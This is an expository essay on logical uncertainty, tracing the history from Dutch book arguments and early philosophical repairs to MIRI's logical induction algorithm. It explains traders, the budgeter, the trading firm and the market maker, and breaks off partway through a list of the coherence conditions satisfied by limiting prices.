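The usual defence of the axioms is that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But suppose someone puts a price of 10 cents on a ticket that pays a dollar if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A bookie who has computed the digit can buy or sell that ticket at a guaranteed profit. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that the bookie needs only one logical fact that the other person lacks. That person loses the bet because they have not done a long calculation, which is hardly irrational.

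### What philosophers proposed

I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited powers. He later described "dynamic" probabilities, which can change through thought alone. In 1967, Leonard Savage asked for a theory that accounts for the cost of thinking. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute it to comply with the standard theory, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize.

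Also in 1967, Ian Hacking replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as a given person knows. On his account, someone who knows A and knows that A implies B does not know B until they draw the inference. Before then, their probabilities need not reflect it.

Daniel Garber proposed his repair in 1983 to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein's general relativity explained the shift in 1915, and physicists counted this in the theory's favour. But under Bayes' theorem, it seems the shift could not raise the theory's probability, because physicists were already certain of it. Garber replied that what they had newly learned was that the theory implies the shift. He added sentences of the form "A implies B" to the language, treated them as having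 no inner structure, and let the reasoner be unsure of them. The main constraint is that a reasoner certain of both A and "A implies B" must be certain of B. In 2026, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* suggested much the same constraint as a possible compromise between logical omniscience and complete ignorance of logic.

These repairs allow logical uncertainty but don't specify how much of it to have. Hacking's rule applies once someone has drawn an inference, but before that, 10% and 90% are equally acceptable probabilities for the digit of π. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to all proposals that merely suspend a logical constraint until somebody proves it.

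### Coherence as a destination

The notion of coherence used in the 2013 result goes back to Haim Gaifman's work of 1964. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, describe coherent probabilities as the knowledge of someone who has thought forever. This person has proved every provable statement, refuted every refutable one, and given the rest probabilities that are consistent with one another. No computer can reach this state, but one might get closer and closer to it.

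Abram Demski gave a way of doing so in 2012. His construction builds a theory at random:

1. Start with the axioms of a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic.
2. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely.
3. Add it to the theory if it is consistent with everything there so far. Otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

The probability of φ is the chance that it ends up in the finished theory. No program can carry out step 3 exactly, because a contradiction may take arbitrarily long to find. A program can instead check only short proofs for contradictions, then recalculate as it allows longer ones, and its answers converge on the right probabilities.

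Demski's prior gives a positive probability to every sentence consistent with T, since any such sentence could be drawn first. A later version, which Scott Garrabrant describes in the series of posts *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, draws random programs that print sentences. If a 20-bit program prints only φ, and φ is consistent with T, then φ has a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. One short program can also print infinitely many axioms, so an infinite theory can have a positive probability.

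Another difficulty is revising such probabilities when proofs arrive. Suppose a mischievous teacher chooses which true theorems to prove to a reasoner that is undecided about B. A proof that B implies C makes B less likely, because it rules out the case where B is true and C is false, and a proof that not-B implies D likewise makes B more likely. Demski found that, for a large class of priors, the teacher can push B's probability up and down forever. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Sam Eisenstat's solution, which treats the random list of sentences as the order in which the reasoner will learn them. Any sentence that does not contradict the list so far has at least its original chance of coming next, so the teacher cannot push its probability below that.

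Convergence on a coherent assignment is still only an asymptotic guarantee, and a weak one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that a reasoner can easily end up certain of exactly the provable sentences by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing this to 1 when a search finds a proof. It is completely wrong about each theorem until it finds the proof, and by then it no longer needs a probability. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* objects that when probabilities are computable only in the limit, nobody can tell at any stage how close an estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on limits, but they can usually say how fast their estimates improve.

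### What nothing computable can have

Gaifman also proposed how a reasoner should learn from examples. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If this is true, a reasoner that checks more and more even numbers should, on his proposal, approach certainty that it holds for all of them.

Will Sawin, then at Princeton, and Demski found at a MIRI workshop in July 2013 that this proposal has an unwelcome consequence. MIRI released their report in December 2014. They showed that no computable procedure can converge on probabilities with all of these properties:

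- A true claim that every number has some checkable property gets probability 1.
- No true sentence gets probability 0.
- The probabilities obey some basic rules of coherence. For example, if A has probability 1 and A implies B, then B has probability 1 and its negation has probability 0.

The conflict arises with sentences slightly more complex than Goldbach's conjecture, such as the twin prime conjecture, which says that *for every* number *there is* a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. A self-referential sentence S of this form, similar to the liar sentence G, shows what goes wrong. S is true exactly when, for every positive level and every stage, the reasoner's estimate of S's probability falls below that level at some later stage.

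1. Suppose S is false. Then from some stage on the estimates stay above some positive level, say above 0.01 after stage 1,000. This is a true claim that every later estimate has a checkable property, so its probability converges to 1. It implies that S is false, so the probability of S converges to 0. But estimates that stay above 0.01 cannot converge to 0, so S must be true.
2. Since S is true, the estimates keep dipping below every positive level. They also converge, so they converge to 0. The reasoner ends up certain that a true sentence is false.

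In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) wanted probabilities that learn from examples, as Gaifman asked, and that also leave some chance for anything possible, since no evidence can raise a probability of 0. They knew that the strictest version of this open-mindedness conflicts with Gaifman's condition. Consider the sentence "some number encodes a proof in T that 0 = 1". If T is consistent, it can prove of each particular number that it doesn't encode such a proof, but by Gödel's theorem it cannot refute the sentence itself. Strict open-mindedness therefore requires the sentence to have a positive probability, while Gaifman's condition requires 0. Hutter and colleagues adopted a weaker version of open-mindedness that is compatible with Gaifman's condition. Probabilities that meet both requirements exist, but by Sawin and Demski's theorem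 no program can approximate them, even if it runs forever.

The 2026 paper also attributes the problem to Gaifman's condition. In its exact form, the condition requires the probability of "some number has property F" to equal the limit of the probabilities of "one of the numbers up to *n* has property F" as *n* grows. Any probabilities that respect Peano arithmetic and meet this condition must give 1 to every arithmetical truth, even those that have no proof, and 0 to every falsehood. This is because calculation determines the probabilities of the simplest sentences, the condition then determines those of sentences with one more "some" or "every", and so on.

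Demski's prior lacks this property. If a generalisation is true but T cannot prove it, its negation is still consistent with T and could have been drawn first, so the generalisation never reaches probability 1. This seems the easiest of the properties to give up, because checking finitely many cases gives no conclusive grounds for certainty, and a machine cannot use probabilities that no program can approximate.

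### A different question

In June 2014 MIRI released Christiano's *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, which proposes a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. Christiano thought the main difficulty was relaxing logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner to satisfy it without losing useful inferences. He also suggested treating a mathematical theory as a hidden structure that constrains what people observe. Garrabrant and colleagues include the paper, along with Hacking's, among those that enforce a constraint only once someone has proved it.

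Soares and Benja Fallenstein surveyed the problem in *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty* (2015), the third of six reports on MIRI's research agenda. They described a box in which an elaborate machine sends a ball out through one of two chutes. Someone who has the full blueprint but no time to work out where the ball will go has to treat both exits as possible, although one is logically impossible. They asked what these impossible possibilities are and what probability a reasoner should initially give each one, and wrote that no satisfactory theory existed.

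They still had self-modification in mind, but their questions apply to any known program. In 2013 the main question was whether an agent could certify everything its successor would do. In 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gave the example of an agent choosing between quicksort and mergesort to sort a dataset. Running both to compare them would defeat the purpose, so the agent has to choose by making good use of what it knows about sorting in general.

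So the goal had become to explain how to reason well with too little time. An agent that must judge its successor would need such an account, but would need more than that to decide whether to switch the successor on. Sensibly assigning a 10% probability to a digit of π having a particular value is very different from being assured that a rewrite fails less than once in 10⁸ attempts.

### Respecting logical relations before proving them

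Suppose a program f prints 0, prints 1 or runs forever on each input. A good reasoner should notice, even before it can run f on 7, that "f(7) = 0" and "f(7) = 1" cannot both be true, and give them probabilities that add up to at most 1. Coherence in the limit does not require this, so a reasoner could satisfy it and still give both sentences probability 1 until it runs the program.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues therefore introduced *inductive coherence*, which they had first called uniform coherence. It concerns patterns that a fast program can write down. Imagine that such a program produces three lists of sentences, and that the time it needs to reach the *n*th entries grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Suppose also that, for every *n*, T can prove that exactly one of the three *n*th sentences is true. Then the probabilities that the reasoner gives those three sentences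 on its *n*th round of thinking must add up to a total that approaches 1 as *n* grows. The definition has two further conditions:

- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
- If a fast program lists sentences each of which provably implies the next, the probability given to the *n*th sentence on round *n* settles towards a limit.

If a fast program lists only theorems, the probability the reasoner gives the *n*th theorem on round *n* must approach 1. If the program lists pairs of provably equivalent sentences, the difference between their probabilities must approach 0. Both requirements hold even if the proofs grow faster than exponentially. Coherence in the limit also follows, because a list may repeat the same sentence forever.

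They proved that a version of Demski's prior with random programs meets the definition. On round *n*, the procedure draws 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits and runs each as a program for 2ⁿ steps. It rejects the claims a program prints if a sufficiently short proof shows that they contradict the claims already accepted. The probability of φ is the chance that φ is among the claims that remain. By round 5, calculating it means averaging over 2¹⁰²⁴ possible draws. The definition allows this because it requires only the program that lists the pattern to be fast and doesn't limit how long the reasoner spends on each round.

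### Getting the frequencies right

An inductively coherent reasoner need not assign a probability of 10% to the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7, as its inventors acknowledged. That probability comes from observing that about a tenth of the known digits are 7s, and the reasoner has no logical relation it could use to connect those digits to the distant one.

Garrabrant and six co-authors had devised the *Benford test* for this kind of judgement. It is named after Benford's law, under which about 30.1% of the numbers in many collections begin with the digit 1. The test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that starts with 27 and 7,625,597,484,987. The next number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Nobody can compute its first digit, and the later numbers are far larger. A reasoner passes if its probability for "the *n*th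 number begins with 1" approaches log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. This is the right answer assuming the first digits look random, meaning that no fast program can pick out a part of the sequence where 1 is unusually common or rare.

Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor studied a more general version, which MIRI announced together with inductive coherence. A forecaster predicts the results of large computations after seeing those of smaller ones, and may have to wait arbitrarily long to learn whether it was right. Forecasters are usually judged by their regret, which is how much worse they have done than their best rival. Long delays make regret misleading. Suppose one coin toss decides the next ten predictions, another the next thousand, and another the next million, and the forecaster learns each result only after the whole block. The best forecast is always 50%. But after each block, either a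 rival that always says heads or one that always says tails will have a far better record, because the latest block outweighs all the earlier ones.

The three researchers dealt with this by scoring forecasters on a sparse selection of their predictions, spaced so that the answer to each arrives before the next scored prediction, which means one lucky toss counts only once. Their algorithm converges on the best possible predictions, but they could give only very weak bounds on how long this takes.

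### Why one method did not do both

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* had listed as an open question whether one reasoner could be uniformly coherent and pass a generalised Benford test. When MIRI announced the two partial solutions, it said that neither method seemed to help with the other problem and that the two methods looked hard to reconcile.

Demski's prior handles logical relations by discarding contradictions, but it can assign a wrong probability without any contradiction. For example, a random program can print only a claim about one distant digit of π. The digits computed so far do not contradict that claim, so they do not affect how many such programs print "7" for that digit.

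Copying frequencies causes the opposite problem. Suppose A implies B, and A belongs to a class of sentences that have been true 60% of the time, while B belongs to a class that has been true 50% of the time. A forecaster that copies both frequencies gives A a higher probability than B, even though B must be true whenever A is. To fix this, the forecaster must move at least one probability away from its class's frequency, and each sentence has logical relations to infinitely many others that its probability must also respect. The forecaster must also choose which class to use, since any sentence belongs to many. Later in 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues obtained both properties from a single algorithm, logical induction, by treating probabilities as prices in a market.

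## How logical induction works: beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat every sentence of a formal language as a stock. A share of a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.7 offers to buy or sell shares of φ for 70 cents each. If the reasoner's probabilities are bad, someone else can make money by trading with it.

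Prices make it easier to combine different kinds of knowledge. Suppose again that A implies B, and that a forecaster has copied frequencies to price A at 60 cents and B at 50. A trader can sell one share of A, buy one share of B, and keep the 10-cent difference. If A is true, so is B, and the dollar from B covers the dollar owed on A. If A is false, the trader owes nothing. Another trader may know nothing about the implication but track how often sentences like B are true, and profit whenever their prices stray from that frequency for long. Prices that give neither trader a lasting profit must be consistent with both the implication and the frequencies.

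### Prices, theorems and worlds

In this framework, a market is an infinite series of price lists, one for each day, that a computer can calculate. A day is a round of thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a large spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for each day, which the reasoner fills in that day. They want the entries written out because otherwise it is unclear what the reasoner already knows. Most people know that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but they have to stop and count if the sentence has many more ones. The spreadsheet records what the reasoner believed before counting any further.

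A deductive process outside the market supplies the theorems. It releases a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws any, much as mathematicians might submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. In the standard example, the process has released by day *n* every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner takes the released sentences as true and has to price all the others, preferably long before any proof arrives.

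Traders often hold shares of sentences that nobody has settled yet, and the framework uses "worlds" to value those shares. A world labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", so exactly one of φ and "not φ" is true in it. It does not have to respect arithmetic, so the 87,653rd digit of π is 7 in some worlds and 3 in others. Sentences about every number, or about some number, count as indivisible units, so a world can even label Goldbach's conjecture true and "10 is the sum of two primes" false. The plausible worlds on a given day are those in which all the theorems released so far are true.

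The framework avoids logical omniscience because a world that contradicts arithmetic stays plausible until the deductive process releases theorems that rule it out. Such worlds serve as the impossible possibilities that Soares and Fallenstein asked about in 2015. A computer can keep track of them, because a truth table is enough to check whether a finite set of true-or-false labels fits a finite list of theorems.

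### Trades and traders

A trader supplies a trading strategy for each day. The strategy is a formula that takes all prices up to and including that day's and gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy. Negative numbers are sales. A trader may sell shares it does not own, and then owes $1 per share if the sentence is true.

Suppose φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and a trader buys 3 shares of φ and sells 2 shares of ψ. The purchase costs $1.20 and the sale brings in 60 cents, so the order costs 60 cents net. Garrabrant and colleagues write it as −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. Putting in 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one gives the trader's profit in each kind of world:

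| | φ true | φ false |
|---|---|---|
| ψ true | +$0.40 | −$2.60 |
| ψ false | +$2.40 | −$0.60 |

If the deductive process now releases the theorem "ψ implies φ", worlds in which ψ is true and φ is false are no longer plausible. The trader's worst possible loss falls from $2.60 to $0.60, although neither sentence has been proved or disproved.

Some trades make money without relying on any theorem. Every world gives φ and "not not φ" the same label, so their shares are always worth the same. One trader buys *d* shares of the cheaper sentence and sells *d* shares of the more expensive one, where *d* is the difference between their prices in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel out in every world, so the trader keeps 1 cent. In general, it makes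 *d*² dollars.

If the gap stayed at 10 cents, this trader would earn a dollar every hundred days forever. Its total profit stays finite only if the squares of the daily gaps have a finite sum. Since the trade carries no risk, another trader could double the size of its order every day. To keep that trader's profit finite too, the market must close the gap very quickly in the long run.

A similar trade involves a sentence and its negation. The essay *Market Logic I* gives an example in which S costs 50 cents and "not S" costs 45. Buying a fifth of a share of each costs 19 cents and is certain to pay 20. In an earlier draft of logical induction, a special rule let traders exchange matching shares of S and "not S" for cash, and similar rules covered the other logical connectives. The published version doesn't need these rules, because traders can bet on any combination of sentences built with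 "and", "or" and "not", and every world assigns truth values that follow the rules for those connectives.

### What counts as exploitation

On any day, everything a trader has bought, sold and paid so far has a net value in each plausible world. A trader *exploits* the market if, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, these values never fall below some fixed floor but can rise without limit.

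For example, suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process releases the theorem on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. From then on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

A trader can also exploit the market with sentences that never pay out. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the process releases "φ or ψ", at least ten of these shares are worth $1 each in every plausible world, so the trader is up at least $5. If the prices never change, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

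A trader can exploit the market without its winnings ever becoming certain. Suppose the price of a sentence sinks towards zero although the theory cannot refute it. A trader can buy one share for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25, another for less than 12.5, and so on. It spends less than $1 altogether, but its holdings grow without limit in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true. This meets the definition of exploitation even if nobody ever proves the sentence.

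The floor excludes strategies that rely on ever larger stakes. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on. Each time it holds a larger batch, there is a plausible world in which it loses more than it could have lost before. Its possible losses have no limit, so it does not exploit the market even though it makes money on every round.

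A market is a logical inductor if it meets the *logical induction criterion*, which is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A trader is polynomial-time if the number of steps its program needs to write down the strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

The definition uses polynomial time partly for convenience. Counting only traders whose running time grows in proportion to *n* would give a less capable reasoner that needs less computing power. Whatever the limit on traders, the market must be able to use more computing power than any one of the traders it has to withstand.

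### A weaker Dutch book argument

Under the Dutch book argument of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, any sure loss counts against a reasoner, however much logic the bookie must know to arrange it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* recounts that Hacking and Eells had both called for a weaker standard. Garrabrant and colleagues also credit the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued in 2013 that computational complexity theory has to be part of any answer to logical uncertainty. They weakened the Dutch book argument by limiting the bookie's computing time and ignoring any winnings that stay finite. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, summarises the result as a weak "no Dutch book" condition, under which an efficient bookie cannot win arbitrarily large amounts unless it is willing to risk arbitrarily large amounts.

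A bookie whose program already contains the 87,653rd digit of π can win some money from a logical inductor that prices the digit at 10 cents. Once the deductive process has computed the digit, the price moves towards its correct value and the bookie stops profiting. To exploit the market, the bookie would have to beat its prices on one new digit after another. If the positions of those digits grow fast enough, no known polynomial-time program can do this, so 10 cents is a safe price.

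This weaker criterion is realistic about what a reasoner can know, but it also tolerates very large mistakes. A reasoner can lose a million dollars to a single trader and still satisfy the criterion, as long as the losses eventually stop mounting. Under the classical argument, even a one-cent Dutch book makes a reasoner irrational.

The scope of the criterion depends on how much good reasoning a polynomial-time trader can capture. In the comments on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield pointed out that mathematicians often believe a conjecture because it resembles something they already know, before any theory explains the resemblance. Euler, for instance, found the sum of the reciprocals of the squares by treating sin(*x*)/*x* like a polynomial, long before a theorem justified this. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that if people have some procedure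 for making such inferences, presumably a polynomial-time trader could trade using it, and the market's prices would have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' judgements.

Mike Shulman, a mathematician, doubted that many real analogies take the form this requires, two lists of sentences that a fast program can write out and match one for one. Benson-Tilsen agreed, so he relied instead on the more general argument about human procedures. That argument seems right if human insight is an efficient computation that produces predictions about sentences. But it only shows that a suitable trader exists, not which trader it is or how many days the market needs to catch up with it.

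### A sentence about its own price

A trader's strategy may depend on today's prices, which must themselves be prices that traders cannot exploit. Because of this circularity, there may be no acceptable price. A program calculates the prices and arithmetic can describe programs, so Gödel's method yields a sentence χ that means "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents".

If χ trades at 49 cents, it is true, and buyers make 51 cents a share. If it trades at 50 cents or more, it is false, and sellers keep the full price. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above would profit at every price. Given a new sentence of this kind each day, the trader would exploit any market.

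Garrabrant and colleagues exclude this trader by requiring every strategy to vary continuously with prices, so a small enough change in price changes the order only slightly. Each strategy must be a formula that combines prices and fractions using only operations that cannot produce a sudden jump: addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division whose divisor is never less than 1.

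A permitted trader might buy one share of χ at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change gradually in between, so that it buys half a share at 49.5 cents and nothing at 50. The market can then set the price at 50 cents, where the trader does nothing. The trader may switch from buying to selling over a range as narrow as a millionth of a cent, but there will still be a price in that range at which it doesn't trade.

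A trader with a continuous strategy can, in effect, read prices only to a limited precision. At a price of exactly 50 cents χ is false, so selling is profitable, but a trader that sells at that price must also sell at slightly lower prices, where χ is true and selling loses money. If the trader buys at still lower prices, then at some price just under 50 cents it neither buys nor sells, and the market can settle at that price.

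The same reasoning works for any threshold. Suppose each day there is a new sentence that is true exactly when its price on that day is below 80 cents. If the price were well below 80 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days, wait for the deductive process to confirm that the sentence was true, and make at least 20 cents each time. If the price were well above 80 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling. The daily price of a logical inductor therefore approaches 80 cents. It eventually gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 it will be on, and the share of these sentences that are true repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to 80%. If the price looked more than 80% likely to end up below the threshold, traders would buy, and if it looked less likely than that, they would sell.

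Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a question from a friend who owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you are confident that you will, your probability is too high for the claim to be true. If you are confident that you won't, your probability is low enough to make the claim true. The only stable response is a probability so close to 80% that you can't predict the scanner's reading.

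The 2013 approach avoided the liar paradox by representing its own probabilities slightly imprecisely. In logical induction, the imprecision is in the traders' strategies. Garrabrant and colleagues believe that something like continuity is necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself. They suspect that other reasoners with limited computing power could also use continuity to avoid the paradoxes.

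### The budgeter

Every day, the algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders, combines them into one large trader, and sets prices at which that trader gains almost nothing.

The *budgeter* limits how much each member of the combined trader can lose. Without this limit, one member's losses could wipe out the winnings of all the others.

**What goes in:** a budget of *b* dollars, one trader's strategies up to today, past prices, and the theorems released so far.

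The output is a strategy for today that makes the same trades, scaled down if necessary so that the trader cannot lose more than *b* dollars in total in any plausible world.

Suppose the budget is $5 and the trader has already lost $3 in some plausible world, leaving it $2 there. If today's order would lose another $4 in that world, the budgeter halves the whole order. It does this calculation for every plausible world and applies the largest cut that any of them requires. If the trader's own trades had already lost the full $5 in some world that was plausible at the time, the budgeter permanently stops it from trading.

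There are infinitely many worlds, but the trader has traded only finitely many sentences, so the budgeter needs to check only the finitely many ways of labelling those sentences true or false. The possible loss from today's trades depends on today's prices, which aren't yet set, so the amount by which the budgeter reduces those trades must be a continuous formula in those prices.

A $5 budgeter doesn't change the trades of a trader that never risks as much as $5. This matters for the proof because any trader that exploits the market has some limit to its possible losses. With a large enough budget, it makes the same trades and still exploits the market.

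### The trading firm

The *trading firm* combines the budgeted traders.

**What goes in:** the number of the day, past prices, and the theorems released so far.

**What comes out:** a single strategy for today that mixes the strategies of many traders.

The firm needs a list that includes every polynomial-time trader. No program can decide in general which programs run in polynomial time, so the firm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, such as *n*² + 5. On day *n* it runs the program for up to that day's limit. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, the firm uses it, and otherwise that entry trades nothing. The list therefore contains all polynomial-time traders and only those.

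On day *n* the firm uses the first *n* traders. It includes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget, and multiplies the trades of trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars by 2^(−k−b). For example, the third trader's copy with a $5 budget gets a weight of 2⁻⁸, or 1/256. The weights for all traders and budgets add up to 1. The firm can calculate the mixture even though there are infinitely many budgets, because the trades made so far have a limited size and any budget above that size leaves them unchanged.

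The weights also limit the firm's losses to $2 in any plausible world. A trader with a budget of *b* dollars loses at most *b* dollars before weighting, and the sum of *b* × 2^(−k−b) over all traders and budgets is 2.

If any trader on the list exploits the market, so does the firm. Suppose the third trader does, and a budget of $5 is enough for it. In a possible world where this trader's holdings are worth $10,000, the firm has 1/256 of that, or about $39, minus at most $2 for everyone else's losses. As the trader's possible winnings grow without limit, so do the firm's, though much more slowly.

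### The market maker

The *market maker* sets the prices.

**What goes in:** any strategy for today, along with past prices.

The output is a list of prices for day *n* at which that strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

On day 10 the permitted gain is already less than a tenth of a cent. A rule that adjusts a proposed price list according to the strategy's trades helps show why such prices exist. For each sentence, the rule takes the proposed price in dollars and adds the number of shares the strategy would buy at the proposed prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. It then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. Adding a number of shares to a price is odd, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit, but it serves the purpose.

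Suppose there is only one sentence, and at price *p* the strategy buys 0.7 − *p* shares, so it buys below 70 cents and sells above. The adjustment rule changes *p* to *p* + (0.7 − *p*) = 0.7, so the only price it leaves unchanged is 70 cents, where the strategy does not trade. If a strategy instead buys one share whatever the price, the rule raises the price to $1 and leaves it there, and the strategy cannot profit because a share is never worth more than $1.

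With many sentences, the price of one may affect the order for another, so the market maker can't adjust them one at a time. But the strategy mentions only finitely many sentences, and the rule turns each list of prices between 0 and 1 into another such list. Because the strategy is continuous, so is the rule. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list unchanged. At that list, for every sentence, one of the following holds:

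- The strategy does not trade the sentence.
- The strategy buys the sentence, and its price is $1.
- The strategy sells the sentence, and its price is $0.

None of these trades can make money in any world.

Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding the unchanged list, and its prices may not be fractions that a computer can write out exactly, so the market maker uses a list that is close enough. It goes through all lists of fractions one by one, checks the strategy's gain in each of the finitely many relevant worlds, and stops at the first list where the gain never exceeds 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The search always succeeds because, by continuity, every price list close enough to the unchanged list qualifies. This search is one reason the algorithm is far too slow to use in practice.

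The 2013 proof also relied on a fixed point, but it had to cover every sentence at once, and no algorithm could find it. The market maker needs only an approximate fixed point for the finitely many sentences in today's strategy. It can give all other sentences a price of 0 until some trader mentions them.

### Why no trader can exploit these prices

Each morning, so to speak, the trading firm takes the past prices and produces its strategy for the day. The market maker takes that strategy and produces the day's prices, which are the reasoner's new probabilities. The firm never needs to know today's prices in advance, because its strategy is a formula that covers every possible price. The proof that the result is a logical inductor is then short:

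1. Suppose some polynomial-time trader exploits the prices. It appears somewhere on the firm's list, say as number *k*. The firm leaves out its trades before day *k*, but this changes its total by only a finite amount.
2. Its possible losses have a limit. With a budget of *b* dollars above that limit, the budgeter leaves its trades alone, so the budgeted copy exploits the prices too.
3. The firm holds 2^(−k−b) of that copy's trades, and its other members together can lose at most $2. So the firm also exploits the prices.
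4. But the market maker lets the firm gain at most 1/2 dollar on day 1, 1/4 on day 2, 1/8 on day 3, and so on. The firm's total gain in any world therefore stays below $1 for ever, and it cannot exploit the prices. This contradicts step 3, so no such trader exists.

Theorems affect prices only through the budgets. The market maker does not use them, and it limits the firm's gains in every world, including worlds that the deductive process has already excluded. Before the process releases "1 + 1 = 2", a trader with a budget of $5 that buys the sentence at 50 cents can hold about ten shares, since there is a plausible world in which they are worthless. After the release, no such world remains, so the trader can keep buying without limit. Traders that keep selling the sentence now lose money in every plausible world until their budgets run out. The firm's combined strategy then buys the sentence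 at nearly any price below $1, and the market maker has to raise the price to almost $1 to stop the firm from gaining.

The deductive process could even replace its basic sentences with serial numbers, so that the algorithm received only messages such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true" and "number 8517 is false". Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it would still arrive at accurate beliefs about arithmetic, or about set theory if the messages came from a set-theory prover. Some sentences could also describe the pixels of a webcam image, and the algorithm would then learn about the camera's surroundings and logic together.

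### Earlier relatives

Garrabrant and colleagues took the idea of mixing every possible method, with less weight for those further down a list, from Ray Solomonoff. In 1964 he proposed predicting a sequence of observations by combining the predictions of all computer programs, with more weight for shorter programs. Each of his programs has to predict the whole sequence, whereas a trader in a logical inductor need not predict anything. For example, the trader that compares φ with "not not φ" removes an inconsistency from the prices without any information about whether φ is true or what it means. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is one of the main reasons their method works, since each trader can contribute one small piece of knowledge to a set of beliefs that no single trader could have produced.

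"Logical Induction" describes its method of turning bets into beliefs as an extension of 2012 work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock on learning in prediction markets. In that work, each trader has its own probability for an event and bets the share of its wealth that maximizes long-run growth. The market price is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. Suppose two equally rich traders give an event probabilities of 80% and 40%. The price is 60 cents, and if the event happens, the first trader ends up twice as rich as the second. Bayes' theorem would give the same 2-to-1 ratio for two hypotheses that started out equally likely and assigned the event those probabilities. Money thus moves to the traders who were right, which gives their probabilities more weight in later prices. The budgeter and the trading firm have a similar effect in logical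 induction.

The market maker closely resembles *defensive forecasting*, which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced in 2005. A forecaster has to announce a probability for an event, and an opponent then bets on or against the event. The forecaster knows the opponent's strategy in advance, and the size of the bet varies continuously with the probability announced. If there is a probability at which the opponent would not bet, the forecaster announces it. If the opponent would bet on the event at every probability, the forecaster says 100%, and if it would always bet against the event, the forecaster says 0%. The opponent can never gain, whether or not the event happens. This is the market maker's method for a single sentence, where Brouwer's theorem reduces to the fact that a continuous quantity cannot change from positive to negative without passing through zero.

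In defensive forecasting, however, the forecaster learns the outcome after each round, which settles the bets. Many sentences that a logical inductor prices will never have an outcome, because the theory can neither prove nor refute them. Traders may hold shares in them forever, so Garrabrant and colleagues had to define winnings and losses by what is still plausible on each day.

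## What a logical inductor guarantees, and when

Garrabrant and colleagues derived dozens of theorems about consistency, frequencies and learning from the logical induction criterion, which refers only to traders and their profits. Most of the proofs assume that the prices have a certain flaw, describe an efficient trader that would make unlimited money from it at limited risk, and conclude that a logical inductor cannot have the flaw. The trader may have to wait any length of time for its money, so the theorems describe the long run without giving a time by which the prices must behave well.

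Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day *n*, in dollars. T is a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic, and the deductive process eventually releases everything T proves. The example traders below switch abruptly between buying and selling. The framework forbids this, so the full proofs use continuous versions.

### Where prices settle

As *n* grows, the price of each sentence φ, written Pₙ(φ), converges to a fixed number, P∞(φ). If the price instead fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60. It would make at least 20 cents each time and never have more than 40 cents at risk.

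The limiting prices are also coherent. This follows from three conditions:

- If T proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
- If T refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
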